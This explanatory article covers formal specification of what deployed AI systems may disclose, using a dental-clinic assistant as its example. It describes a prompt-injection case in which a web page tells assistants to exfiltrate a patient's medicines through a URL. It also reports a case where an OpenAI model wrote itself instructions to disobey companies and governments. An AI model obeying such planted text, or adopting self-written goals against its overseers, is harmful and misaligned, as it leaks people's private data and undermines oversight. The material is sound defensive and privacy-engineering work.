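# Formal specification of what a deployed AI system may reveal to its users and third parties

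## The parties, the channels and what a specification has to state

A disclosure specification for an AI system states precisely what each person or organisation involved with the system may learn from it. The methods for writing one come mostly from computer security and cryptography, where researchers have spent decades defining what it means for a program to keep information secret, and partly from the philosophy of privacy. They became relevant to AI when businesses gave customers access to language models and connected those models to their own records. Such a system holds information from several parties, and most of its work is passing information between them. A rule against revealing anything would stop it from working, so the specification has to separate the information flows the service needs from the ones it must prevent.

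### How a deployed model works as a service

A language model takes in text and produces text. The company that runs the model, the provider, often sells access to many operators, the businesses that build services on it. Each operator writes a program around the model. When a user sends a message, this program combines it with the operator's standing instructions (which the user usually cannot see), the conversation so far and any records it has fetched from the operator's database, and sends the combined text to the provider. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a calendar, an email service or a search engine. The operator's program typically carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model produces a reply.

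The model retains nothing between conversations, so the service must store anything that should carry over. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an arrangement in which the model outputs requests to create, read, change or delete files in a directory, and the operator's application carries out these requests and keeps the files. Providers store data too. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and these can include users' messages and the model's replies. Some of its features also store data they need to work.

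### A dental clinic's assistant

Suppose a dental clinic offers its patients an assistant built this way. The clinic is the operator, and a separate company provides the model. The assistant reads the booking calendar and the patients' records, sends claims to an insurer and looks up answers to general questions through an outside web search. Ana and Ben are patients. Ana is booked for a tooth extraction at ten o'clock on Tuesday, and her record lists a blood thinner that the dentist needs to know about.

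Ben asks which appointments are free on Tuesday morning. The clinic has places at nine, ten and eleven, and the assistant offers him nine and eleven. The reply is correct, but it depends on Ana's booking. If she had cancelled, the assistant would have offered ten as well. Ben now knows that ten o'clock is unavailable, but not who has it or why.

### Who can observe what

A channel is any route by which a party can observe the system. The clinic's assistant has channels besides the chat window.

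| Party | In the clinic | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ben, while he writes to the assistant | The replies, any file or message the assistant makes for him, and how long each reply takes |
| Operator | The clinic | The patients' conversations, its own records and memory files, the tool calls its program carries out, and its own logs |
| Provider | The company that runs the model | All the text the clinic's program sends to the model and all the text that comes back |
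| Third party whom the records describe | Ana, during Ben's conversation | Nothing of the conversation, only its effects, such as a changed booking |
| Third party that receives a tool call | The insurer and the search company | The claims and the search queries |
| Third party that supplies outside material | The owner of a web page | Requests for the page, including anything the assistant writes into the address |
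| Third party on the network | Whoever runs the wireless network Ben uses | The timing and length of encrypted messages |

A party's row depends on the conversation. Ana is a third party when Ben is writing and a user when she writes herself. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, likewise defines operators and users by their position in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are. The list of parties also tends to grow. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, points out that a single workflow may combine a model, a retrieval system, outside tools and downstream services that different organisations maintain. In its example, an assistant gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has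 the address, so a specification has to cover failed runs as well as successful ones.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels for systems in which several AI agents divide up a task: the final output, messages between agents, tool-call arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. In one healthcare example, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, so checking only the confirmation would have missed the leak. In tests on five models from 2024, protected data outside the permitted set appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. The standard is strict because it counts a needless copy inside one company's system as a leak even if no outsider reads it.

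Listing a system's channels is more useful than listing its databases. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compared agents that draw on memory, on retrieved documents and on tools, and found that leakage through tools depended heavily on what the attacker could observe and on the provider. Two services with identical databases can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal. Checking a system also adds channels. Investigators need logs to reconstruct an error by a medical assistant, and Jenkins and colleagues observe that those logs may hold intimate information about the patient.

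Some channels also bring text into the system, which makes prompt injection possible: someone plants instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them. Suppose Ana asks the assistant about care after an extraction, and the search returns a page with a planted instruction for AI assistants to copy the patient's medicines into the address of their next page request. The model receives the clinic's instructions, Ana's question and the planted instruction as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably prevents it from following the planted instruction. If it does, the page's owner learns Ana's medicines from an ordinary page request.

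Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information they need not follow, but it also warns that a model may not always behave as the company intends. In *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues' report of a November 2025 seminar, the Microsoft researcher Giovanni Cherubin calls prompt injection the main security threat to language models and finds inherent limitations in each type of defence so far. A cautious specification for the clinic therefore allows for the possibility that the model will follow instructions a stranger has put in a document or search result.

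### Five parts of a usable specification

"The assistant keeps patient data private" is too vague to be a specification, because nobody could use that sentence alone to judge from a record of the assistant's actions whether it had complied. Among other things, it leaves out what exactly must be protected. Günnemann and colleagues note that an auditor must first choose whether to protect single documents, all the data belonging to one user, or particular secrets that several users share. For the clinic, this could mean Ana's X-ray report, everything about Ana, or the number of an insurance policy that covers her whole family.

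The sentence also omits whom the data is private from. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More et al., 2026) describes an employee whose company provides an assistant that runs on another firm's model. Her trusted environment includes the company's computers but not the model. Someone who uses a chatbot alone at home may trust only their own device. Yet when the same researchers reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type, more than three quarters proposed a method meant for every use, and more than half did not discuss where the method might fail.

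A specification has to state which disclosures it permits, because almost any useful service reveals something. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) points out that even a simple password checker violates a rule that outputs must not depend on the secret, because whoever types a guess learns whether it was right. Answering Ben's question about free appointments also reveals something.

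A usable specification therefore has five parts: the secrets, the observers, the channels, the permitted disclosures and the assumptions. For Ben's question the clinic could write:

1. Secrets: everything in the clinic's records about patients other than Ben, including their names, appointments, treatments and medicines.
2. Observer: Ben, who may type anything he likes and ask as often as he likes.
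3. Channels: the text of the replies, and any file or message the assistant sends him.
4. Permitted disclosure: for each appointment time in the next four weeks, whether it is free.
5. Assumptions: the calendar is accurate, and neither the clinic's staff nor the provider passes records to Ben by another route.

Each line is written down largely so that readers can find out if it is wrong. The third leaves out the time a reply takes, so the specification gives no protection if Ben can learn something from a delay. The fifth names the trusted parties, meaning those whose misbehaviour would void the guarantee. The clinic also needs different lists for different observers. The insurer may learn Ana's treatment and its cost but not the dentist's private notes, and the search company should receive no patient data. Contracts can also give the clinic a reason to keep patient data from the search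 company. OpenAI excludes web search with live internet access from the agreement under which it handles data protected by HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

El Yagoubi and colleagues put most of these parts into symbols. They write *V* for the set of protected fields and *A* for the smaller set that the task requires, and they allow *A* to differ from channel to channel. A leak occurs when some field *v* that is in *V* but not in *A* turns up in some channel *Cⱼ*:

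sim(*v*, content(*Cⱼ*)) > τ

Here sim scores how closely the channel's content matches the field, and τ is the score above which they count as a match. The tests assume one of three levels of adversary: no attacker, an outsider who plants material that the agents will read, or an attacker who controls one of the tools or agents. Administrators of the underlying computers are out of scope, so these tests give the clinic no evidence about a dishonest hosting company.

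The formula has no term for the observer. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) add one in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, with a rule that takes the value, its type, the channel and the recipient and returns either "allow" or "sanitize". They ran the same tasks with more agents in different arrangements, and the share of cases in which data reached a newly added recipient rose from zero with the original two agents, when there was no new recipient to reach, to as much as 52.2%. Surface leakage, which does not single out those recipients, stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so that measure alone would not have shown the increase.

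### Properties of one run and properties of many

Some disclosure rules concern a single run of the system, meaning everything that happens from a request to its completion. Examples are "No reply to Ben contains Ana's name" and the leak test in *AgentLeak*. One transcript is enough to prove a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run, and defines it as the set of all runs that the rule allows. A system satisfies the property when every run it can produce is in that set. The paper's example is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file.

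Other rules concern how runs compare. One example from the same paper is a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs, which no single slow response breaks because the average depends on the rest. Clarkson and Schneider call these rules hyperproperties and define one as a set of sets of runs, where each set of runs is a system the rule allows. Secrecy often needs this form because a reply can be harmless in itself and still differ from the reply that a different secret would have produced. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that what a party observes does not depend on information it may not learn.

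For example, suppose the assistant handling Ben's request avoids offering the appointment right after an extraction, because extractions tend to overrun. It then offers Ben only nine o'clock if Ana's ten o'clock appointment is an extraction, but nine and eleven if it is a cleaning. Either reply lists only free appointments and mentions no other patient, so a reviewer who reads it finds nothing wrong. But if Ben knows this rule and can see on the clinic's website that eleven is free, he can work out what kind of treatment the ten o'clock patient is having.

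Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, analyse a similar assistant, which may reveal when its user is busy but not the reason. Their rule compares any two runs, *t* and *t′*:

if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

In the clinic, low(*t*) is what Ben typed together with anything public, and hi(*t*) is the other patients' records. D reduces those records to what Ben may learn, which is whether each time is free. The term obs(*t*) is what Ben receives, and α keeps only the parts that matter, such as the times offered and any reason given for them, so a different greeting does not count as a difference. The two runs above have the same message from Ben and the same free times but different offers, so together they break the rule. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises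 a false alarm will not detect any violation of the rule.

To find the fault, a tester has to put Ben's question to two copies of the system whose records differ only in Ana's treatment, or reason about the program itself. Logs from the live service contain only one of these runs, since Ana had only one kind of appointment that Tuesday. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the tester has to put the question to each copy many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

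Updates can also introduce leaks without adding any new behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is restricted to always output the secret, it reveals the secret, even though every run it now produces was possible before. The clinic could have the same problem if its assistant used to offer Ben one free time at random, and a new version always offers nine o'clock when Ana has an extraction and eleven when she has a cleaning. A rule about single runs that held for the old version still holds for the new one, because every run of the new version was possible in the old one. But the new version breaks the rule against revealing Ana's treatment, so the clinic would have to check that rule again after every update.

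## What it means to trust a party

The clinic's specification counts a party as trusted when the guarantee relies on its good behaviour. People also call a party trusted when it is allowed to see confidential information, or when the assistant should do as it asks. A specification that uses "trusted" in all three senses will usually misclassify at least one party.

### Knowing, instructing and enforcing

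The insurer may learn that Ana had a tooth extraction because it pays for the procedure. But it has no authority over the assistant, so if it returned a claim with the line "send the rest of her file", the assistant should not comply. The rule that keeps Ana's treatment from Ben doesn't rely on the insurer either, because it covers only what Ben learns from the assistant.

Ben may instruct the assistant to find a free time, book it or cancel it. He is not allowed to learn about Ana's treatment. The specification does not rely on him at all, because it allows him to type anything.

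Suppose a contractor wrote the program that fetches the clinic's records and removes other patients' names before the text reaches the model. She tested it on invented patients and has no access to the live service. She is not allowed to read Ana's record, and the assistant takes no instructions from her, but the guarantee still depends on her work because a mistake in her filter could let Ben see Ana's name. If the provider used a secure processor for remote attestation (signed evidence of which software is running), the guarantee would depend on the processor's maker in the same way.

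The provider has all three roles. It receives the clinic's text, its rules for the model override the clinic's, and the clinic relies on it to run the model it sells. The claim that the provider will keep the clinic's rules needs its own evidence, but it is easy to confuse with the claim that the provider may hold the clinic's records when one party has all three roles.

The clinic's specification should list what each party may know under permitted disclosures and what the guarantee relies on under assumptions. Authority to instruct the assistant also matters, because an instruction can cause a disclosure. A receptionist may tell the assistant to email X-rays to patients, but that permission should not let her have Ana's X-ray emailed to a friend. The clinic therefore has to check both who requested each disclosure and who will receive it.

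### How a party might misbehave

Once the clinic decides not to trust a party, it still has to state what that party might do. Cryptographers have standard assumptions for this.

An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure exactly, but it keeps everything it receives and works out whatever it can from it. An honest-but-curious provider would return the model's true replies to the clinic while searching the stored conversations for patients on blood thinners. A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way. A malicious provider could add a line to the clinic's instructions that makes the model ask every patient for a home address.

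A covert party falls between these, breaking the procedure only when it expects to get away with it. A protocol designed for covert parties guarantees that the other parties will detect cheating with probability at least ε. If ε is 0.5, a party that cheats has at least an even chance of being caught, which the designers judge is enough to deter it.

Collusion is a separate matter, since curious, covert and malicious parties can all pool what they have learned. Suppose the insurer knows that Ana had an extraction on Tuesday but not at what time, and Ben knows that ten o'clock on Tuesday was taken but not by whom. If the clinic had only one booking that day, together they know the time of Ana's extraction, even though neither received anything the specification forbids. The clinic must either write a list for each group that might collude or assume that no group will.

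Some systems depend entirely on that second choice. *Kangaroo* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes earlier schemes that spread a computation over three cloud servers and assume the servers do not collude. One common method splits a secret number into three random pieces that add up to it and gives each server a different pair. A single server learns nothing about the number because it lacks one piece, but any two servers together hold all three and can add them to recover it.

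Designers avoid treating every party as malicious, because protecting against a stronger adversary usually requires more resources. For example, a provider could give its customers a mathematical proof that it ran the right language model, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods for this are thousands of times slower than running the model without a proof.

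### Would a provider risk its reputation?

Xu and colleagues argue that a provider need not be modelled as malicious, because tampering would hurt its reputation. Their system uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of comparisons, such as whether a patient is over 60. A server holds the trees and a client holds the patient's details. The client encrypts the details and the server computes on the encrypted values, so neither learns what the other holds. The system can evaluate 969 trees, with 411,825 nodes in total, in roughly a minute, or about 60 milliseconds per tree.

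The argument has several premises. Clients must be able to notice tampering and show that the provider was responsible. The provider must stand to lose more from exposure than it gains by cheating, and whoever decides to tamper must be someone who bears that loss. Some of this fits in a formula. Let *G* be the gain from cheating unnoticed, *L* the loss from exposure and ε the probability of exposure. Cheating does not pay as long as

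ε*L* > (1 − ε)*G*

For a company with thousands of customers, *L*, the loss from exposure, is probably very large, which is the best point in the argument's favour. But if ε, the chance of exposure, is one in a hundred, the loss has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter a breach of trust, and as ε approaches zero no reputation is valuable enough.

So a lot depends on whether clients would notice. Pal and colleagues consider a provider that charges for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one. The clinic would receive ordinary-looking replies from either model. Pal and colleagues propose that the user hide three test tokens (words or parts of words) at random places in an encrypted prompt. The provider returns the model's raw scores for every position, and the user compares the scores at the three hidden positions with values calculated in advance. In their tests, scores from repeated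 runs of the same model differed by at most 10.90 in total. Scores from a model given one more training step differed by at least 471, and those from the other substitutes they tried differed by more. With a prompt of 100 tokens, a provider guessing the three positions would be right about once in 177,000 attempts.

The check therefore raises ε a great deal, but only for this kind of cheating and only when it is in place. It requires a method of running the model on encrypted text and a trusted party to calculate the reference values. Even with the check, if the model picks its next word partly at random, the provider can claim that any word with a nonzero chance of being picked was picked that way, so a customer cannot prove from one odd reply that the provider interfered.

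Copying is even harder to notice, because it leaves no trace in the replies. Encryption stops the server in *Kangaroo* from reading the client's data, so Xu and colleagues rely on its reputation only to rule out tampering. The clinic's provider receives readable text, and the fear of being caught altering a reply does not deter it from copying a record. Even with encryption, a security proof for an honest-but-curious server assumes that the server sends the prescribed messages, so it does not cover a server that sends malformed ones and learns from how the client reacts.

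The last premise fails when the tamperer is not the company. An intruder, or an administrator about to leave, does not bear the loss of the company's customers. Reputation also does little to deter a seller that could reappear under another name. Pal and colleagues consider markets in which anyone with spare computers can offer to run a model and few buyers vet the sellers, and they assume no limits on what a seller may try.

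The premises describe a covert provider, one that would tamper if nobody could tell. They do not justify assuming that the provider always follows the procedure. A clinic that finds the argument persuasive should assume a covert provider and state which check would expose tampering and how often it would do so.

### Dividing trust between two machines

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) shows how precisely a specification can divide trust. A company wants to run its language model mostly on other people's hardware without letting them copy it. The protocol splits the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up most of the model, between a trusted machine called Charlie and an untrusted one called David. David does most of the computation, and Charlie's share should be small, for example a tenth of what running the whole model would take. David may learn the user's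 question, the model's answer and its own part of the weights. The security definition requires that everything David sees could have been convincingly simulated from those items alone.

Each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, *W*, and then applies a simple fixed function. Charlie and David hold tables that add up to *W*, so each can multiply by their own table and Charlie can add the results. But if Charlie sent David the plain numbers, David would see each layer's input and could often work out its output. After enough questions, he could solve for *W* with ordinary algebra.

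Charlie therefore adds a random number before sending anything. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 5, of which Charlie holds 3 and David holds 2. All arithmetic is done modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 after 100. The layer's input is 3.

1. Charlie draws a random number, 60, and sends David 3 + 60 = 63.
2. David multiplies by his weight and returns 2 × 63 = 126, which is 25 modulo 101.
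3. Charlie subtracts 2 × 60 = 120, or 19 modulo 101, which he worked out beforehand. That leaves 6.
4. Charlie adds his own part, 3 × 3 = 9, and gets 15, which is the right answer, 5 × 3.

David sees only 63. Since Charlie was equally likely to draw any number from 0 to 100, 63 was equally likely whatever the real number was.

Besides Charlie's honesty, the guarantee assumes that messages between the machines always arrive unaltered and that the split is safe, meaning that David's part gives him no real advantage in rebuilding the model over someone who can only ask it questions. Jain and colleagues suggest choosing the split with a heuristic from a companion paper, under which Charlie keeps the components that contribute most to each table. If the heuristic leaves too much in David's part, the proof remains valid but the model is exposed.

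This protects the weights from an honest-but-curious David. A malicious David might also return wrong numbers, so Charlie can check them and abort. Jain and colleagues call a protocol *t*-integral (they write "*t*-integrity") if, for every question *x* and every strategy David can run in reasonable time,

Pr[Π(*x*) ≠ Θ(*x*) | Π(*x*) ≠ ⊥] ≤ *t*

Here Π(*x*) is the protocol's answer, Θ(*x*) is the answer the whole model would give, and ⊥ means that Charlie aborted. The stated aim is for Charlie to accept a wrong answer only with negligible probability, but the formula is much stricter. If Charlie's check misses one altered answer in a million and David alters every answer, Charlie accepts a wrong answer once in a million runs, which meets the stated aim. But the formula counts only runs in which Charlie did not abort, and in all of those the answer is wrong, so the probability is 1. To match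 the stated aim, the formula should instead use the probability that Charlie does not abort *and* the answer is wrong. Neither version guarantees an answer, since David can make Charlie abort every time.

The design protects the provider's weights but not the user's question, which both machines receive in readable form. If the clinic installed such a system with its own computer as David, the weights would be safe from the clinic, but Ana's privacy would be no better than before.

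### Whether to trust the model

The clinic's model has to read Ana's record to do its job, so it is trusted in the sense that it is allowed to know her secrets. Whether a guarantee can rely on the model to keep them depends on how it behaves.

On average, current models appear to follow their developers' published rules fairly well. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how they should behave, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. Both tests predate OpenAI's newest models, but when OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect it (CNA, *OpenAI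 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Instructions can also come from the model itself. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Model Self-Writing Its Own Instructions*, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had written itself instructions that no user or developer had given, including one to disobey companies and governments. OpenAI described such cases as rare, easy to detect and without effect on the replies, and it has fixed them.

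An average score is the wrong measure for prompt injection because an attacker chooses the text and can keep trying. If a planted instruction works once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. Designs against prompt injection therefore assume that the model will follow any planted instruction, and they limit the damage with ordinary software that the instruction cannot override.

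The clinic's program could run web searches in a separate conversation that contains Ana's general question but none of her records. If a web page contained a request for her medicines, the model could not reveal them, because they are not in that conversation. The program could also open only addresses that the search returned, so that the model cannot write her medicines into one. Other designs label each piece of text by whether its source is trusted, and the program restricts what the model can do after reading it.

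The drawback is less useful search results. If a search leaves out Ana's blood thinner, it will find less relevant advice about bleeding after an extraction. A simple program also cannot enforce every rule. If the insurer needs a written summary of Ana's treatment, somebody has to judge whether any sentence in it repeats the dentist's private opinion. The clinic can give that job to a person or a second model, or rely on the first model, and the list of assumptions should include its choice.

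### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties

AI developers train their models to give different parties different authority, so trust in this sense is about who may instruct the model. OpenAI's first Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) already used each message's role to decide which instruction wins a conflict. In the October 2026 version, each rule has one of five levels. The following table takes these levels from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI calls operators "developers".

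| Level of the rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation |
| System | Only OpenAI, which adjusts these rules to the setting and the user's age |
| Developer | The operator |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Context alone, if it makes a different wish clear |

OpenAI sets the limits, operators direct their services within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this ranking essentially unchanged. Third parties have no level in it. The February 2025 version, discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ranked untrusted material last and had the model ignore instructions in it by default. The Spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk.

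Outsiders who have no authority over the model still get protection. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and then asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The email should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. The same rule covers what a user has confided about a friend. A user may be allowed to know a secret and to tell the model what to write, but that does not make it proper for the model to include the secret.

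Anthropic also ranks itself first, then operators, then users, but more loosely. The January 2026 text of Claude's Constitution compares an operator to an employer whom the model trusts a good deal but not unconditionally, and a user to an adult member of the public using the operator's service. Operators can narrow what the model does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests, so a user's claim sometimes outranks an operator's instruction. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI, which writes rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character.

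Anthropic lets Claude decline to reveal an operator's confidential instructions or which company's model a product uses, but Claude may not deny being Claude. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with so that they can go elsewhere. OpenAI's February 2025 Spec had the model withhold an operator's instructions if the operator marked them confidential or if revealing them might harm the operator, and allowed it to share harmless, useful details. The October 2026 Spec adds that ChatGPT users should be able to learn the important rules behind its behaviour, mainly from the Spec itself. This commitment applies to OpenAI as the operator of its own products and does not require other operators, such as a dental clinic, to publish anything.

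### When a user asks about hidden instructions

Suppose the clinic has told its assistant to mention the clinic's whitening treatment whenever a patient asks about stained teeth, and to keep these instructions confidential. Ana asks the assistant whether it has any hidden instructions. Reciting them would break the clinic's rule, but answering "no" would be a lie, which Anthropic forbids and which conflicts with OpenAI's requirement that the model be truthful about what it knows and does. The assistant can follow both companies' rules by replying, "Yes, the clinic has given me instructions, and I can't share them."

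That reply discloses that instructions exist, so the clinic should list their existence as a permitted disclosure. This reveals little, since nearly every operator writes instructions. An operator that wanted to hide even this would need the assistant to reply "I can't discuss how I'm set up" every time, including when it has no instructions, because declining only when it has them would reveal that they exist.

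Ana can use the same trick to learn what the instructions contain. She asks whether they mention insurance, and the assistant truthfully answers "no". She then asks whether they mention whitening, and it replies that it can't say, so she can infer that they do. To protect the contents, the assistant has to decline both questions, even though an honest "no" to the first seems harmless.

Ana can also learn about the instruction without asking. If the assistant brings up whitening every time she mentions a stain, she can guess why. An operator can keep the wording of an instruction secret, and perhaps the reason for it, but not its effect on what users read. If Ana asks whether the assistant recommended whitening because the clinic told it to, answering "no" would again be a lie, and refusing to answer would nearly confirm that it did. The clinic would do better to permit the true answer, since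 she has good reason to want to know whether the advice is a sales pitch.

All of this assumes that the model follows its rules. Ben can rephrase his questions as often as he likes, and the clinic has no more reason to rely on the model to follow its rules here than it had with planted instructions. The clinic should write instructions that it would be willing to see published, and keep door codes, passwords and other patients' names out of them.

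## Comparing the service with an ideal one

So far the clinic's specification is a list of what each party may learn. Cryptographers usually write the same thing as a description of an ideal service, which is imaginary and perfectly trustworthy. It takes in everyone's secrets, does the work and gives each party exactly what it may have. They then try to prove that a party learns nothing from taking part in the real system that it would not have learned from the ideal service. Whoever writes the specification does not have to foresee every way a secret might get out, because anything the ideal service does not hand over counts as protected.

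### The simulator

*Enforcing ideal-world leakage bounds in real-world secret sharing MPC frameworks* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2018) compares an ideal world with the real one. In the ideal world, a user sends a secret *x* to a trusted third party, which computes *y* = *f*(*x*) and sends back *y*. In the real world there is no such party, so the user splits *x* into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers. The servers exchange messages until each has a share of *y*, and the user adds up those shares. The protocol is correct if the sum always equals *f*(*x*).

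A correct protocol can still leak information. To check for leaks, the cryptographer considers one party's view, which consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives. She then writes a program, called a simulator, that must imitate the whole view using only what the ideal service would give that party.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pacifo*, state the requirement for a client who sends an encrypted picture to a server that runs an image classifier. The client's input is *A*, the result it gets back is *out*, and the server's model weights are *M*:

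View(client) ≈ SimClient(*A*, *out*)

View(server) ≈ SimServer(*M*)

The condition on the client's view protects the server, because the client could have produced everything it saw from its own picture and the result. The condition on the server's view protects the client. The server has no proper output, so its simulator works from the weights alone. If the specification lets the server learn something more, such as the size of the picture, a leakage function *L* lists it and the simulator receives that too:

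View(server) ≈ SimServer(*M*, *L*(*A*))

The sign ≈ means "computationally indistinguishable". Imagine a tester who receives either a real view or a simulated one and has to say which it is. The views are indistinguishable if every tester *D* that runs in a reasonable time gives nearly the same answers on both:

|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(simulated) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the cryptographic keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks so fast as the keys grow that the tester's advantage is useless in practice. Some protocols are secure even against a tester with unlimited time. In the earlier example from *SLIP-SEC*, a simulator that knows nothing about Charlie's number can pick a number from 0 to 100 uniformly at random. That number has exactly the same distribution as the message Charlie sent David, so no tester could tell them apart.

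To see why this amounts to secrecy, suppose the picture is Ana's X-ray and the server has a method for working out from its view whether she has a cavity. The server can also run the simulator on its own weights and apply the method to the output. That output doesn't depend on Ana's X-ray, so the method does no better than guessing. A method that works on real views but fails on simulated ones would distinguish them, and the proof rules that out.

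The proof must cover the messages that the protocol sends. In *Pacifo*, the server sends the client one encrypted result, but the proof for the client concerns encrypted copies of the model's weights, which the server never sends. It therefore remains open whether the encrypted result leaks information about the weights, although the paper's security definition is standard.

### An ideal service for the clinic

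For Ben's question about free appointments, the clinic could write this ideal service:

1. Take Ben's message, the clinic's calendar and the provider's model.
2. Reduce the calendar to a list of the free times in the next four weeks.
3. Run the model on Ben's message and that list, and on nothing else.
4. Give each party its proper output and its leakage.
5. Erase everything else.

| Party | Proper output | Leakage function |
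|---|---|---|
| Ben | The reply | Nothing |
| The clinic | Any booking Ben makes | The text of the conversation |
| The provider | Nothing | The time of each request, and the length of the text rounded up to the next thousand tokens |
| The insurer, the search company and Ana | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whoever runs Ben's wireless network | Nothing | The time and length of each encrypted message |

A claim for Ana's extraction needs a separate ideal service, in which the insurer's proper output is the treatment and its cost.

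Step 2 gives Ana most of her protection. Without it, the model would read the whole calendar and might again offer Ben only nine o'clock because Ana's extraction is likely to overrun. A real system that gave the same reply would pass the comparison, since the ideal service would have given that reply too. The proof can show that the system matches the ideal service, but somebody has to judge separately whether the ideal service is adequate.

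The provider's row does not match the clinic's service. The clinic's provider receives readable text, so the accurate entry would be "the entire text". A proof with that entry would be easy but worthless, because a simulator that receives the entire text can reproduce everything the provider sees. Almeida and colleagues likewise note that, under their own definition, every program is secure if its leakage function covers all its inputs. Readers of a security theorem should therefore check the leakage function first.

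Their example of a more useful leakage function comes from a program that finds the smallest of several secret numbers held as shares. Keeping the outcome of each comparison secret would be slow, so the program publishes whether each number is smaller than the smallest so far. With the numbers 52, 31 and 40, the servers learn that the second is smaller than the first and that the third is not smaller than the second. The declared leakage is the order of the numbers, not their size. The researchers' tool checks that the program always publishes the same thing for two lists with the same order, and they prove that the messages between the servers then reveal no more than the order. When a program sorts a list, they have it shuffle the list first, so the comparisons look random to a server that does not know the shuffle.

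### Running a model on text the provider cannot read

To make the provider's row true, the provider would have to run the model without reading its input. Cryptographers do this mainly with secret sharing or homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute directly on encrypted numbers. Both methods handle addition and multiplication well, but they are slow at other steps a model needs, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

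*Pacifo* replaces that step with the formula 0.495*x*² + 0.5*x* + 0.0656, which uses only addition and multiplication. The client also runs the first layers, taken from a public model, unencrypted on its own device. The fastest version classifies one small picture in 16.9 seconds with 88.2% accuracy. An earlier system took 368 seconds on a different processor and reached 90.3%.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, apply secret sharing to language models. The client splits its prompt between two servers, which both know the model. The guarantee assumes that they follow the procedure and do not collude. For each expensive step, which the researchers call a gate, the servers reveal to each other a masked value

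*x̂* = *x* + *r* mod 2ⁿ

where *x* is the secret number and *r* is a fresh random number that neither server knows. As in *SLIP-SEC*, the masked value gives no information about *x*. The servers then use keys prepared in advance to turn *x̂* into shares of the gate's correct result. Somebody has to prepare those keys, and the design assumes a dealer who does so.

The leakage function for a gate covers only its shape: how many comparisons it makes and at what length, how many intervals it divides the numbers into, and how many values it looks up. In the security theorem, the simulator for one server receives that server's shares of the input and output, the shape and the masked values. The simulator must use these to reproduce everything else the server sees during the gate.

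Even the number of intervals can reveal secret information. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 15 and then wrap around, and a gate treats 0 to 7 differently from 8 to 15. The servers work with *x̂*, which is *x* shifted by *r*, so the intervals have to shift by *r* too. If *r* is 3, the lower half moves to 3 to 10, and the upper half splits into 11 to 15 and 0 to 2, making three intervals. If *r* is 0 or 8, there are only two. If a server could tell from the size of its key that there were two intervals, it would know that *r* was 0 or 8. Since it also sees *x̂*, it would have two candidates for *x* instead of sixteen. FuseFSS therefore pads the intervals to a fixed number, so the shape is the same for every *r*.

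The overhead is still high. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one pass over 128 tokens with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 1.07 seconds on two powerful graphics processors. The servers exchanged 0.78 gigabytes of data and used up 11.9 gigabytes of single-use keys. The clinic would need a far larger model and two companies willing to run it jointly without sharing what they see.

### What the proper output gives away

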